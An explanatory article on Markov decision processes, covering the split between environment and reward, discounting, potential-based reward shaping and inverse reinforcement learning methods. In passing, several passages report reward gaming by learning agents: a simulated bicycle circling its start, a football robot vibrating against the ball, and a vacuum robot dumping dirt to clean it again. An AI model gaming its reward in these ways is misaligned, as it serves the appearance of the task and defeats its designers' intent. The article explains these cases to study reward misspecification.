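# Environment and reward in Markov decision processes: what behaviour reveals about goals and how goals can be specified

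## What a Markov decision process is, and which part states the goal

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a decision maker sees the state of a system and picks an action. The system then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the decision maker receives a number called the reward. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s for problems such as machine maintenance. It is now also used in economics, ecology and health care, and it is the usual setting for reinforcement learning, in which an AI program learns by trial and error to collect more reward.

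An MDP has two parts. The environment determines what each action leads to, and the reward function specifies what is worth having. Anyone who knows both can in principle work out how to behave. Researchers have also tried to work out the reward from the environment and the observed behaviour. How far they can succeed depends partly on what belongs to the environment and what belongs to the reward function, which is less obvious than it looks.

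### The parts of the model

An MDP is a list $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, \mu, \gamma, R)$, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The dynamics T give the probability T(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property, so the state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The starting distribution μ gives the probability that the process begins in each state. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now. The reward function R gives the number received at each step.

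A policy π says how likely each action is in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward. Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. For an optimal policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over π. If the values inside the square brackets are optimal, the bracketed quantity is the optimal action value Q(s,a), which is the value of taking action a once in state s and behaving optimally afterwards.

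In a small example, a person is in one of two rooms, A and B, and at each step can stay or move to the other room. Each step in A gives a reward of 0, each step in B gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.5. The best policy is to move to B and stay there. A person who stays in B forever collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, so V(B) = 2. A person in A gets nothing for the current step and is in B at the next, so V(A) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The action values show how much value a mistake loses. In A, moving is worth 1 and staying for one step is worth 0.5. In B, staying is worth 2 and leaving is worth 1.5.

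### From machine repair to learning agents

The vocabulary of states and decisions was in place before the model had a name. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described "multi-stage decision processes", in which a physical system has a state and someone must decide, at certain times, what to do with it. Three years later Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied the recurrence

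$$f_N(i)=\max_q\Big[b_i(q)+\sum_j a_{ij}(q)\,f_{N-1}(j)\Big]$$

where f_N(i) is the best expected total over N remaining stages from state i, b is the immediate return from decision q, and the a's are transition probabilities. The problem behind it concerned a machine that turns out items, some of them defective, and sometimes breaks down. The state lists how many items the machine has produced since someone last examined each possible source of failure. The decisions are to carry on, to inspect, or to replace a part, and the aim is the lowest expected cost per item. The recurrence has no discount factor. Bellman proved instead that, if every decision leaves at least some fixed chance of reaching every state at the next stage, the total grows in proportion to N, at the same rate from every starting state.

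Howard (2002) recalled coming to the model through a study for the mail-order retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company on which customers should get catalogues. The problem had about fifty states and one transition per season, and the reward was the marginal profit from a transition less the cost of the catalogues mailed. The best policy did not maximise the immediate return, because a mailing also affects the customer's later states. The predicted gain in profitability was a few percent, or several million dollars a year, and a trial on a closely monitored set of customers confirmed the policy. Howard had found it by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge, but he suspected there was a more direct method. After six months of work he arrived at policy iteration, which computes the values of one policy, switches to any actions that are better under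 those values, and repeats. He did not know of Bellman's similar ideas at the time, though an adviser may have.

Both methods need the transition probabilities in advance, which Sears could supply only because it kept mechanical address records. Reinforcement learning does not need them in advance. The agent tries actions and learns from what happens. Since Chris Watkins's work of 1989, most of the field has described this learning in terms of MDPs.

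### One environment, many rewards

Bellman's recurrence has separate symbols for returns and transitions, but later practice often combined the two. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the usual specifications "couple the dynamics of the environment and the learning objective", and proposed specifying the environment once and defining tasks separately. For example, one agent in an office may have to reach the kitchen and another the conference room, but the corridors are the same for both. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, write the division as M = (E, R), where R is the reward function and E is the rest of the MDP, also known as a controlled Markov process. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to learn from watching experts in the same kind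 of process, commonly written MDP\R.

In the two rooms, changing the reward to 1 in A and 0 in B gives a second task in the same environment, and the best policy reverses. The environment can also change while the reward stays the same. Suppose the reward keeps its original values, 0 in A and 1 in B, but an electrician swaps the two buttons, so that pressing "stay" carries the person through the door and pressing "move" does not. The best button to press in A is now "stay".

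A reward function can therefore travel between environments as a table of numbers. Whether the intention behind it travels too is another matter, since a designer often picks numbers that work given particular dynamics. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) offers a logical language as an alternative to standard rewards for this reason. The designer writes down conditions to satisfy, and a procedure combines them with whatever environment is at hand to produce an MDP in which maximising reward maximises the probability of satisfying them. (The "reward hypothesis", that rewards can capture every goal, is a further claim, which the division itself does not need.)

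### What a reward can attach to

Abel and colleagues allow a reward to depend on the state, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state. They exclude rewards that depend on earlier history. The choice among the three matters even in an environment with two rooms.

Rewards on states alone cannot make "stay wherever you are" the only best policy. Both actions in a room bring the same immediate reward, so staying is strictly better only if the current room has the higher value, which cannot be true of both rooms. A reward that depends on both state and action can make this the only best policy. Suppose the original rewards stay the same, but each use of the door subtracts 1.5. At γ = 0.5, getting to B from A is worth 1, which is less than the 1.5 subtracted, so a person in A stays there. A person in B has no reason to leave.

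Rewards on transitions look more general still, but once the dynamics are fixed they add nothing to what a planner can use. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that a transition reward F can be averaged over the possible next states:

$$f(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,F(s,a,s')$$

Every policy has the same value under f as under F, because value is an expectation and the averaging only takes part of that expectation early. Suppose the door sticks, so that an attempt to leave A succeeds four times in five, and the designer gives a reward of 1 for each successful passage from A to B. The average reward per attempt is 0.8, so the designer could just as well give 0.8 for every attempt, successful or not. The two rewards are equivalent only while the success rate stays the same. If someone oils the hinge and every attempt succeeds, rewarding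 success gives 1 per attempt, while rewarding attempts still gives 0.8. Rewards that are interchangeable in one environment may not be interchangeable in another, which matters a good deal when a reward is inferred in one environment and used in another.

### Parts that are hard to place

The discount factor, γ, is the hardest part to place. Abel and colleagues leave it with the environment, together with the starting state, while White puts it in the task. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) does the same as White: it defines the environment by its states, actions, transitions and starting distribution, then adds R and γ as a pair. One can read γ as a fact about the world, the chance that the process survives another step. But γ also determines how much the future matters, which looks like part of the goal. In the earlier example with a door charge of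 1.5, the person in A stays put at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the prospect of B is worth 9 from A, so the person moves despite the charge, even though the dynamics and the reward are unchanged.

Often γ is used just to keep an infinite sum finite, rather than to represent a fact or a preference. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls it "a kind of mathematical hack dating back to Bellman" and gives an example where it causes the agent to fail. An agent starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5. The steps toward the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, while pushing against the wall at 0 costs 1 unit per step forever. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15, and staying at the wall has infinite cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the wall costs only 10 and reaching the goal costs about 11.4, so the agent that is optimal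 under discounting never reaches the goal. A factor of 0.95 fixes this case, but the designer has to know that in advance. The paper's preferred remedy is an explicit termination action, after which costs stop.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) raises a different objection, which concerns tasks that never end. An optimisation problem needs one number for each candidate solution, but discounted value gives each policy one number per state. This is harmless in a small MDP, where some policy is best from every state. Large systems can represent only a limited family of policies, and one of these may be better from some states while another is better from others. Naik and colleagues recommend maximising average reward per step, which is close to the growth rate in Bellman's 1957 theorem. Their objection has little force where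 a task restarts regularly, because the distribution of starting states provides weights for combining the values into one number.

The classical way to represent the end of a task is an absorbing state, an extra state that the process enters when the task is over and never leaves, receiving zero reward from then on. This adds a state to the environment only to express something about the goal. White instead sets the discount to 0 on the transition that finishes the task. Suppose a chain has three states, and going right from the last one completes the task and returns the agent to the first. The zero discount on that transition makes the product of discounts zero, so later rewards do not count. If the zero were attached to the first state instead, going left from the middle state would also count as finishing.

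White tried these choices on a simulated taxi that was penalised for each step and each turn, with the turn penalty doubled when a passenger was aboard. With a discount of 0.1 on the pickup, the taxi approached the passenger so that it would face a convenient way afterwards, and finished with a total of −7.7. With a discount of 0 on the pickup, it ignored which way it would face afterwards and finished with −8. When the discount of 0 depended on the state instead of the transition, the taxi stayed near the pickup point and never delivered anyone. The rewards and streets were identical in all three runs, so it is hard to regard the discount as just a technical setting.

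The choice of states can also build part of the goal into the environment before anyone writes down a reward. If someone wants only the first visit to B to count, the label "B" is not enough; the state must also record whether the visit has already happened. Pitis gives a subtler example, in which a walker follows a low, middle or high path along a cliff forever, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively, and may jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis also assigns utilities to the routes with jumps, and no MDP with three states and a fixed γ reproduces all the utilities. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the other routes give two of the paths utilities of −30 and −20, which puts them in the wrong order. Pitis derives a discount that may vary with state and action from seven axioms of rational choice, and does not conclude that the utilities are irrational. Pitis also shows how to build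 suitable states by grouping histories that end in the same place and leave the same preferences about what comes next, so what counts as a state depends on what the designer cares about.

Finally, an MDP depends on where one draws the line between the agent and its environment. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, turns of the wheel, or choices of destination. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) points out that the optimal action values generally differ with where this line is drawn, although many learning algorithms behave the same way regardless. The usual rule in reinforcement learning is that anything the agent cannot change at will is outside it. By this rule a robot's motors and sensors are outside the agent, and so is the computation of its reward, even if the circuit for it is inside the robot's casing. The reward must be outside because it defines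 the task, and an agent that could set its own reward as high as it liked would have no task left. The agent may still know exactly how the reward works, since the line marks the limit of its control, not its knowledge. "Environment" here means everything outside the agent, including the reward, whereas the E in M = (E, R) is the MDP without its reward.

### Noisy choice and the inverse problem

A perfectly optimal person reveals little. In the two rooms they go to B and stay whether B pays 1 or 1,000. Much of the theory therefore assumes a noisily optimal policy, which takes better actions with exponentially higher probability:

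$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

This is the softmax formula, and λ > 0 sets the amount of noise. Cao and colleagues derive it from an agent that maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how evenly the choices are spread over the actions. The action values in the formula include the future entropy bonus, and the value of a state becomes V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Every action has some chance of being chosen. A large λ makes the probabilities more even, and as λ approaches 0 the policy approaches the ordinary optimum. Some authors use the ordinary optimal action values, which leave out the entropy bonus, in the same formula, and this generally gives a somewhat different policy.

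The two versions agree in the two-room example because, under both, the better action in each room is worth 0.5 more than the other. With λ = 1, the person in A moves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), about 62%, and the person in B stays with the same probability. With the entropy bonus included, the value of A is about 1.95 and the value of B about 2.95. If the reward in B is 2 instead of 1, the difference between the actions doubles and the probability rises to about 73%, whereas a perfect optimiser would behave exactly as before. Noise in the person's choices therefore lets an observer who knows λ see how strong a preference is.

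Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from such observations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior"; *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it more broadly as modelling another agent's preferences from what it does. Cao and colleagues set aside the statistical side of the problem. Given a long enough record in which every action occurs in every state, an observer can learn the policy and the dynamics as exactly as they like by counting how often the person takes each action and where it leads. Suppose, then, that the observer knows both, along with γ and λ, and knows that the person chooses by the softmax rule. The observer sees the person move 62% of the time in A and stay 62% of the time in B. Which reward functions could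 have produced exactly those numbers, and is "0 in A, 1 in B" the only one?

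## 1998 to 2008: inferring a reward when the environment is known

Engineers and economists worked on versions of this question decades before machine learning researchers did. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which cost functions, if any, a given working controller minimises. Control engineers call this problem inverse optimal control, a name that the *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* entry in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning lists as a synonym for IRL, along with "intent recognition" and "plan recognition".

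Economists came to the problem through forecasting. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical rule fitted to people's past behaviour will probably fail once the government changes its policy, because people adjust their decisions to it. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate things that stay the same under the new policy, such as people's tastes. In MDP terms, behaviour depends on the environment, so a forecaster who expects the environment to change needs to know the reward.

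In 1987 John Rust estimated something like a reward for Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines of the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust assumed that Zurcher was solving a replacement problem much like Bellman's, and used mileage and replacement records to work out which costs best explained his decisions. The model allowed for influences on each decision that Zurcher could see and Rust could not. Under Rust's assumption about how these influences vary, the probability of each choice follows the softmax formula. Rust fixed the discount factor in advance rather than estimating it from the records.

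### Russell's problem and the reasons for it

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the task as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Most work in the ten years after Russell's paper instead studied behaviour in a single known environment.

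Some of the interest was scientific. A biologist who watches bees forage may want to know how a bee weighs nectar against distance or risk, and must infer this from its behaviour. The other motive was practical. Abbeel and Ng reported, from conversations with engineers and their own work on robots, that people usually adjust a reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right. Both could drive, but they did not believe they could write down how much a safe following distance should count against a reasonable speed or a preferred lane. One can easily say that a driver maximises "personal happiness", but it is hard to write that as a function of the positions of cars.

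Inferring the driver's reward can be more useful than copying the driver's actions. Traffic is different on every trip, so a copied sequence of actions is soon useless, and a copied rule gives no guidance in situations the driver never met. A reward can also be used by a different machine. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, mentions optimising the same reward on different hardware, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a learner whose problem has some additional states. These advantages depend on the inferred reward still expressing the person's goal in new settings, which the methods of this period did not guarantee.

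### Changes to a reward that behaviour cannot reveal

The first general result about what behaviour does not reveal about rewards came from work on reward shaping. Designers often speed up learning by adding small rewards for progress, but these can lead to unintended behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

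Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the fault with an agent that moves along a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. Without discounting, a step forward and a step back give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so going back and forth forever eventually earns more than reaching the goal. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of a robot footballer that receives a bonus for getting the ball. The robot vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

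Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds to every transition from s to s′ the amount

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping of this kind leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the dynamics and original reward. Any other extra reward changes the optimal policies in at least one MDP.

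In the two rooms, suppose γ = 0.5, the original reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, and the potentials are Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4. The potentials add 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the reward for entering B, subtract 4 for leaving it, and subtract 2 for each step spent staying there.

| Room and action | Original reward | Extra reward | New reward | Original action value | New action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
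| A, move | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, stay | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| B, move | 1 | −4 | −3 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

The best policy under the new reward is still to go to B and stay, even though the reward looks like a description of someone who likes entering B and dislikes being there. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the better action in each room is still worth 0.5 more than the other. If the designer instead gives the bonus of 2 for entering B but leaves out the charges, the best policy changes, because a person who starts in A collects about 3.33 by going back and forth, compared with 3 by going to B and staying.

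The proof that potential shaping is harmless amounts to adding up the extra rewards along a path. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare it to a fact of physics: the potential energy that a journey requires depends on where it starts and ends, not on the route. The discounted extra rewards over T steps are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

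Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. As T grows, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, provided Φ is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no policy can affect the state in which the process starts. (If the task ends after finitely many steps, the designer should set the potential of the final state to 0.)

Proving the other direction requires only one MDP in which an extra reward F of the wrong form changes the optimal policy. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, adapt the original construction to games with several players. The construction has a start state, a detour state and an end state. From the start, the agent can go to the end directly or through the detour, and it then stays at the end with no further reward of any kind. Let Δ be the extra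 reward for going through the detour minus the extra reward for going directly. If F does not come from a potential, the states can be chosen so that Δ is not zero.

Suppose Δ = 2 and the original reward is 1 for going directly and 0 for everything else. The direct route is better by 1 before shaping, and the detour is better by 1 afterwards. For any positive Δ, an original reward of Δ/2 for the direct route produces a reversal. If Δ is negative, the routes swap roles.

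This construction relies on the designer knowing nothing about the dynamics, so that any state might lead to any other. A designer usually knows more. In a grid of squares, for instance, the designer may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent can't jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential shaping is still the only safe addition in many such cases. Their proof requires that, wherever several next states are possible, the agent might turn out to be able to choose between them. If the designer knows the exact dynamics, other changes become harmless too. With the sticking door, for example, rewarding each success was equivalent to giving a smaller reward for each attempt.

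Designers use the theorem to speed up learning, and the optimal value function is the best potential for this. In the two rooms, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = 2. The shaped reward is then 0 for moving from A or staying in B, and −0.5 for staying in A or moving from B. A learner can therefore choose the best action from the immediate reward alone. In practice the designer does not know the optimal values and has to guess them, for example from the distance to the goal.

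The same theorem limits what an observer can infer about the reward. The rewards "B is worth 1 per step", "entering B is nice but being there is not" and "mistakes are penalised by 0.5" all produce the same best policy, and would do so in any environment if the potentials stayed the same. Noise in the choices does not help the observer tell them apart, because the softmax formula depends only on differences between the values of the actions in a state, so all three rewards predict the same 62%. Only later work gave the full list of rewards that fit a noisily optimal policy.

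### Ng and Russell's condition

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which appeared the year after the shaping theorem, characterises every reward for which a given policy is optimal in a given environment. The derivation assumes that the reward depends only on the state, so one can write it as a list R with one number per state. Relabel the actions so that the observed person always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ the table under some other action a. The values of the observed policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so

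$$V=(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R$$

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no single departure from it does better. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the step that simplifies this: every action in a state brings the same immediate reward, so only the expected value of the next state matters. The expected next value under action 1 must be at least as high as under any other action, or P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives

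$$(P_1-P_a)(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every other action } a$$

These are linear inequalities in R, and their coefficients come entirely from the environment and the observed policy.

In the two rooms, the observed person moves from A to B and stays in B, so action 1 always leads to B and the other action leads to A. The condition is then V(B) ≥ V(A). At γ = 0.5, V(B) = 2R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + R(B), so this reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Any discount factor gives the same result. The true reward satisfies this inequality, but so do a reward of 1,000 in B and 0 in A, and a reward of −5 in B and −6 in A. A reward of zero in both rooms also satisfies it, because both actions are then equally good.

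The all-zero reward makes every policy optimal in every environment, so knowing that a policy is optimal reveals very little about the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore selects, from the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, the one that most separates it from the alternatives. The margin in each state is the value of the observed action minus the value of the next best action, and the selected reward maximises the sum of these margins. (Parr's version of the objective sums over all the other actions, which is equivalent when there are only two actions.) Larger rewards give larger margins, so the procedure also needs a cap on the size of any reward. An optional penalty on the total size favours rewards that are zero in most states. Standard linear programming software can solve this problem.

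With a cap of 1, the margin rule gives rewards of −1 in A and 1 in B. Adding a penalty does not recover the true rewards of 0 and 1. A light penalty leaves the answer unchanged, and a heavy one makes both rewards zero. The error is harmless in these two rooms because −1 and 1 are the true rewards doubled, minus 1. In a task that the person could end at will, however, a reward of −1 in A would be a reason to end it. The rule is a reasonable way to get an answer, but it assumes that people's actions are far better than the alternatives, and the observed behaviour gives no evidence for that.

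The condition also assumes complete knowledge of the policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a second method, for very large state spaces, that represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, and a third for observers who have only a sample of trajectories. Parr calls the proposal for cases without a model of the environment impractical but an important first step.

### Matching an expert without finding the reward

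Abbeel and Ng changed the aim from identifying the expert's reward to performing as well as the expert according to that reward, whatever it is. They assume that the learner knows the MDP\R, which is everything except the reward, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s). In driving, the features could record whether the car has collided and which lane it is in, and the weights determine how much each feature counts. The expert tries to maximise this reward but need not succeed.

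The value of a policy is then

$$w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\ \Big|\ \pi\Big]$$

The vector μ(π) contains the feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy π. The weights w determine the reward, and μ(π) depends on the environment and the policy. In the two rooms, let the features be "in A" and "in B", and let the person start in A. Going to B and staying there gives μ = (1, 1), and never leaving A gives μ = (2, 0). With the true weights (0, 1), the first policy has value 1 and the second has value 0.

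If a learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1. The learner does not need to know which of them is the true one. So the algorithm looks for a policy with nearly the right feature expectations:

1. Start with any policy, and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
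3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy in the environment for a reward with those weights.
5. Compute the feature expectations of this policy, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the learner in the two rooms starts with the policy of never leaving A. The expert's feature expectations minus those of this policy are (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1), so the widest margin comes from weights of about −0.71 for A and 0.71 for B. The best policy for those weights is to go to B and stay. Its feature expectations equal the expert's, so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops. The learner now behaves exactly like the expert, but its weights are not the true ones.

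In larger problems the learner outputs a collection of policies. For any set of weights, including the true one, at least one of these policies does nearly as well as the expert. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the learner can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

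$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

A learner that has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from demonstrations succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Both bounds depend on the number of features, not the number of states, so it helps to describe a large problem with a few features. If the features cannot express the true reward exactly, the loss grows only in proportion to the largest error in approximating it.

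They tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, in which 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The features recorded which of 64 large blocks the agent was in. About one block in ten carried a reward, and the learner was not told which. With 64 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible total reward, the second bound requires about 100,000 demonstrations. In the test, a handful was enough for the learner to perform nearly as well as the expert, so the bound is very conservative.

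The test also included three simpler methods. One copied the expert's action in squares the expert had visited and acted at random elsewhere, and it needed far more demonstrations. The other two used a single rule for all the squares in a block. They did better than copying when there were few demonstrations but never reached the expert's level, because the best move can differ within a block.

Abbeel and Ng's second test used a driving simulator. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a careful one and a "nasty" one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. In every case, the learned policy resembled the demonstration. As expected, the weight on collisions was negative for the careful style (−0.077) and positive for the nasty one (0.234). But nobody had specified a true reward for these styles to compare the weights with, and Abbeel and Ng say their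 theory makes no guarantee about the weights.

The guarantee covers performance only in the environment of the demonstrations, averaged over its starting states. Feature expectations depend on the dynamics, so the match can fail when the dynamics change. The learner may also have found reward weights that happen to work only in that environment, a problem that later work on transfer studied. The guarantee is therefore more useful to someone who wants a car to drive like its owner on the same kind of road than to a biologist who wants to know what bees prefer.

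### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir proposed giving each possible reward a probability instead of looking for a single answer. In their example, an expert keeps choosing an action that can lead back to the same state or on to either of two others. The expert may value any of the three states.

The observer begins with a prior, a probability for each reward before seeing any behaviour. For the behaviour itself Ramachandran and Amir assume the softmax rule with ordinary optimal action values. In place of 1/λ they write α, which measures confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

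$$P(R\mid \text{behaviour})\ \propto\ P(\text{behaviour}\mid R)\,P(R)$$

Suppose an observer of the two rooms thinks the rewards "0 in A, 1 in B" and "1 in A, 0 in B" are equally likely, and sets α = 1. Each time the person moves from A to B, the odds that they prefer B increase by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The probability that they prefer B is about 82% after three such moves and about 99% after ten. The observer can learn from a person who makes mistakes, and can start with a few actions instead of a complete policy.

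A third candidate reward, −1 in A and 0 in B, gives every action exactly the same probability as "0 in A, 1 in B", so further observation never changes the odds between the two from those set by the prior. The method improves on a margin rule by showing this ambiguity instead of hiding it, but it does not remove the ambiguity.

The choice of prior therefore matters, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest several. If most states probably carry no reward, they suggest a distribution that peaks at zero. For planning problems with a few goals, they use one that favours very high and very low rewards. In adventure games, similar situations tend to have similar rewards (once the player has the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked), so they use a prior that links neighbouring states. Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins and sparse rewards can also be read as a prior. Ramachandran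 and Amir prove that, when the observer knows the expert's whole policy and that policy is optimal, Ng and Russell's method gives the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which peaks at zero.

They also prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the best policy for the mean reward function, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. An agent that will act in the same environment can therefore replace the whole distribution over reward functions with its mean.

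The computation is hard because checking how well a reward explains the behaviour requires solving the MDP for that reward, and there are infinitely many rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps through the space of rewards and keeps track of the best policy for the current reward. A small step rarely changes the best policy by much, so a few rounds of policy iteration can update it. On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect experts, PolicyWalk came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value.

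In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) could still cite only fairly simple demonstrations, such as small MDPs. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents *ValueWalk*, which samples action values instead of rewards because computing a reward from action values is much easier than the reverse.

### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

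In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart et al. criticised Abbeel and Ng's approach as ambiguous, because many rewards fit one policy and many policies have the same feature expectations. For example, a taxi driver who averages 5 miles of motorway per trip might drive 5 motorway miles on every trip, or 10 on half the trips and none on the rest. A learner that matches only the average may drive quite differently from the driver on any given day.

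They keep the requirement that the averages match, and add a rule for choosing among the remaining possibilities: take the probability distribution over routes with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread. This avoids building in any regularity that the averages do not require. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is

$$P(\text{route})\ \propto\ \exp\big(w\cdot f(\text{route})\big)$$

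where f counts the features along the route. Routes with equal total reward are equally likely, and a route that is better by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. To find the weights, the learner compares the driver's average feature counts with those the model predicts, raises the weight of any feature the driver uses more than predicted, and repeats until they agree. This is also the choice of weights that makes the observed routes most probable.

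Ziebart and colleagues applied this to GPS records from Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, reports that the data covered 25 drivers and over 100,000 miles. Features such as road type and number of lanes determine the cost of each stretch of road. The learned costs are then used to recommend routes, which include some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. No driver takes the lowest-cost route every time, and the softmax form allows for that. Methods that depend on a wide margin have trouble here because several routes are often about equally good.

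The entropy rule determines which behaviour to predict but does not always determine the reward. In the two-room example, the steps spent in A and B always add up to the length of the run. Weights of (0, 1) and (−1, 0) therefore give every path the same probability, and the model cannot distinguish between them. Ziebart and colleagues promise performance close to the expert's even when the data do not determine the exact reward.

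The rule also handled chance badly. On a road network, a driver's choice of turn almost always determines where the car goes. Gleave and Toyer explain that where outcomes are random, the entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the person's choices, so maximising it favours risky actions. If two actions have the same expected reward, but one has a certain outcome and the other is a coin toss between two outcomes, the rule predicts that people will choose the coin toss two times in three. An observer using the rule who sees people choose it half the time would wrongly conclude that they dislike it.

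In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published the remedy, which is to count only the entropy of each choice given the state at the time. Maximising this causal entropy together with the reward leads to the softmax policy with the future entropy bonus. By 2022 this method had become the most popular form of IRL, and researchers had extended it to neural networks and simulated robots.

The taxi model assigns a cost even to streets that none of the 25 drivers used, because it bases the cost on the type of road and the number of lanes. If drivers avoid one of these streets for some other reason, such as a school at one end, the model can fail to account for it. Gleave and Toyer point out that many rewards are consistent with everything the demonstrator did but lead to different actions elsewhere. An observer who can ask people to compare two options can avoid this problem, though it takes more effort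 from the people.

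## 2016 to 2018: rewards as imperfect statements of what people want

A designer who writes a reward by hand faces much the same problem as an observer who infers one. The designer checks that the reward leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, but many rewards pass that check and lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A standard textbook example is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets a reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In a house with ten patches of dirt, a robot that cleans each patch once collects ten rewards in total, while one that keeps dumping the dirt collects a reward at every other step.

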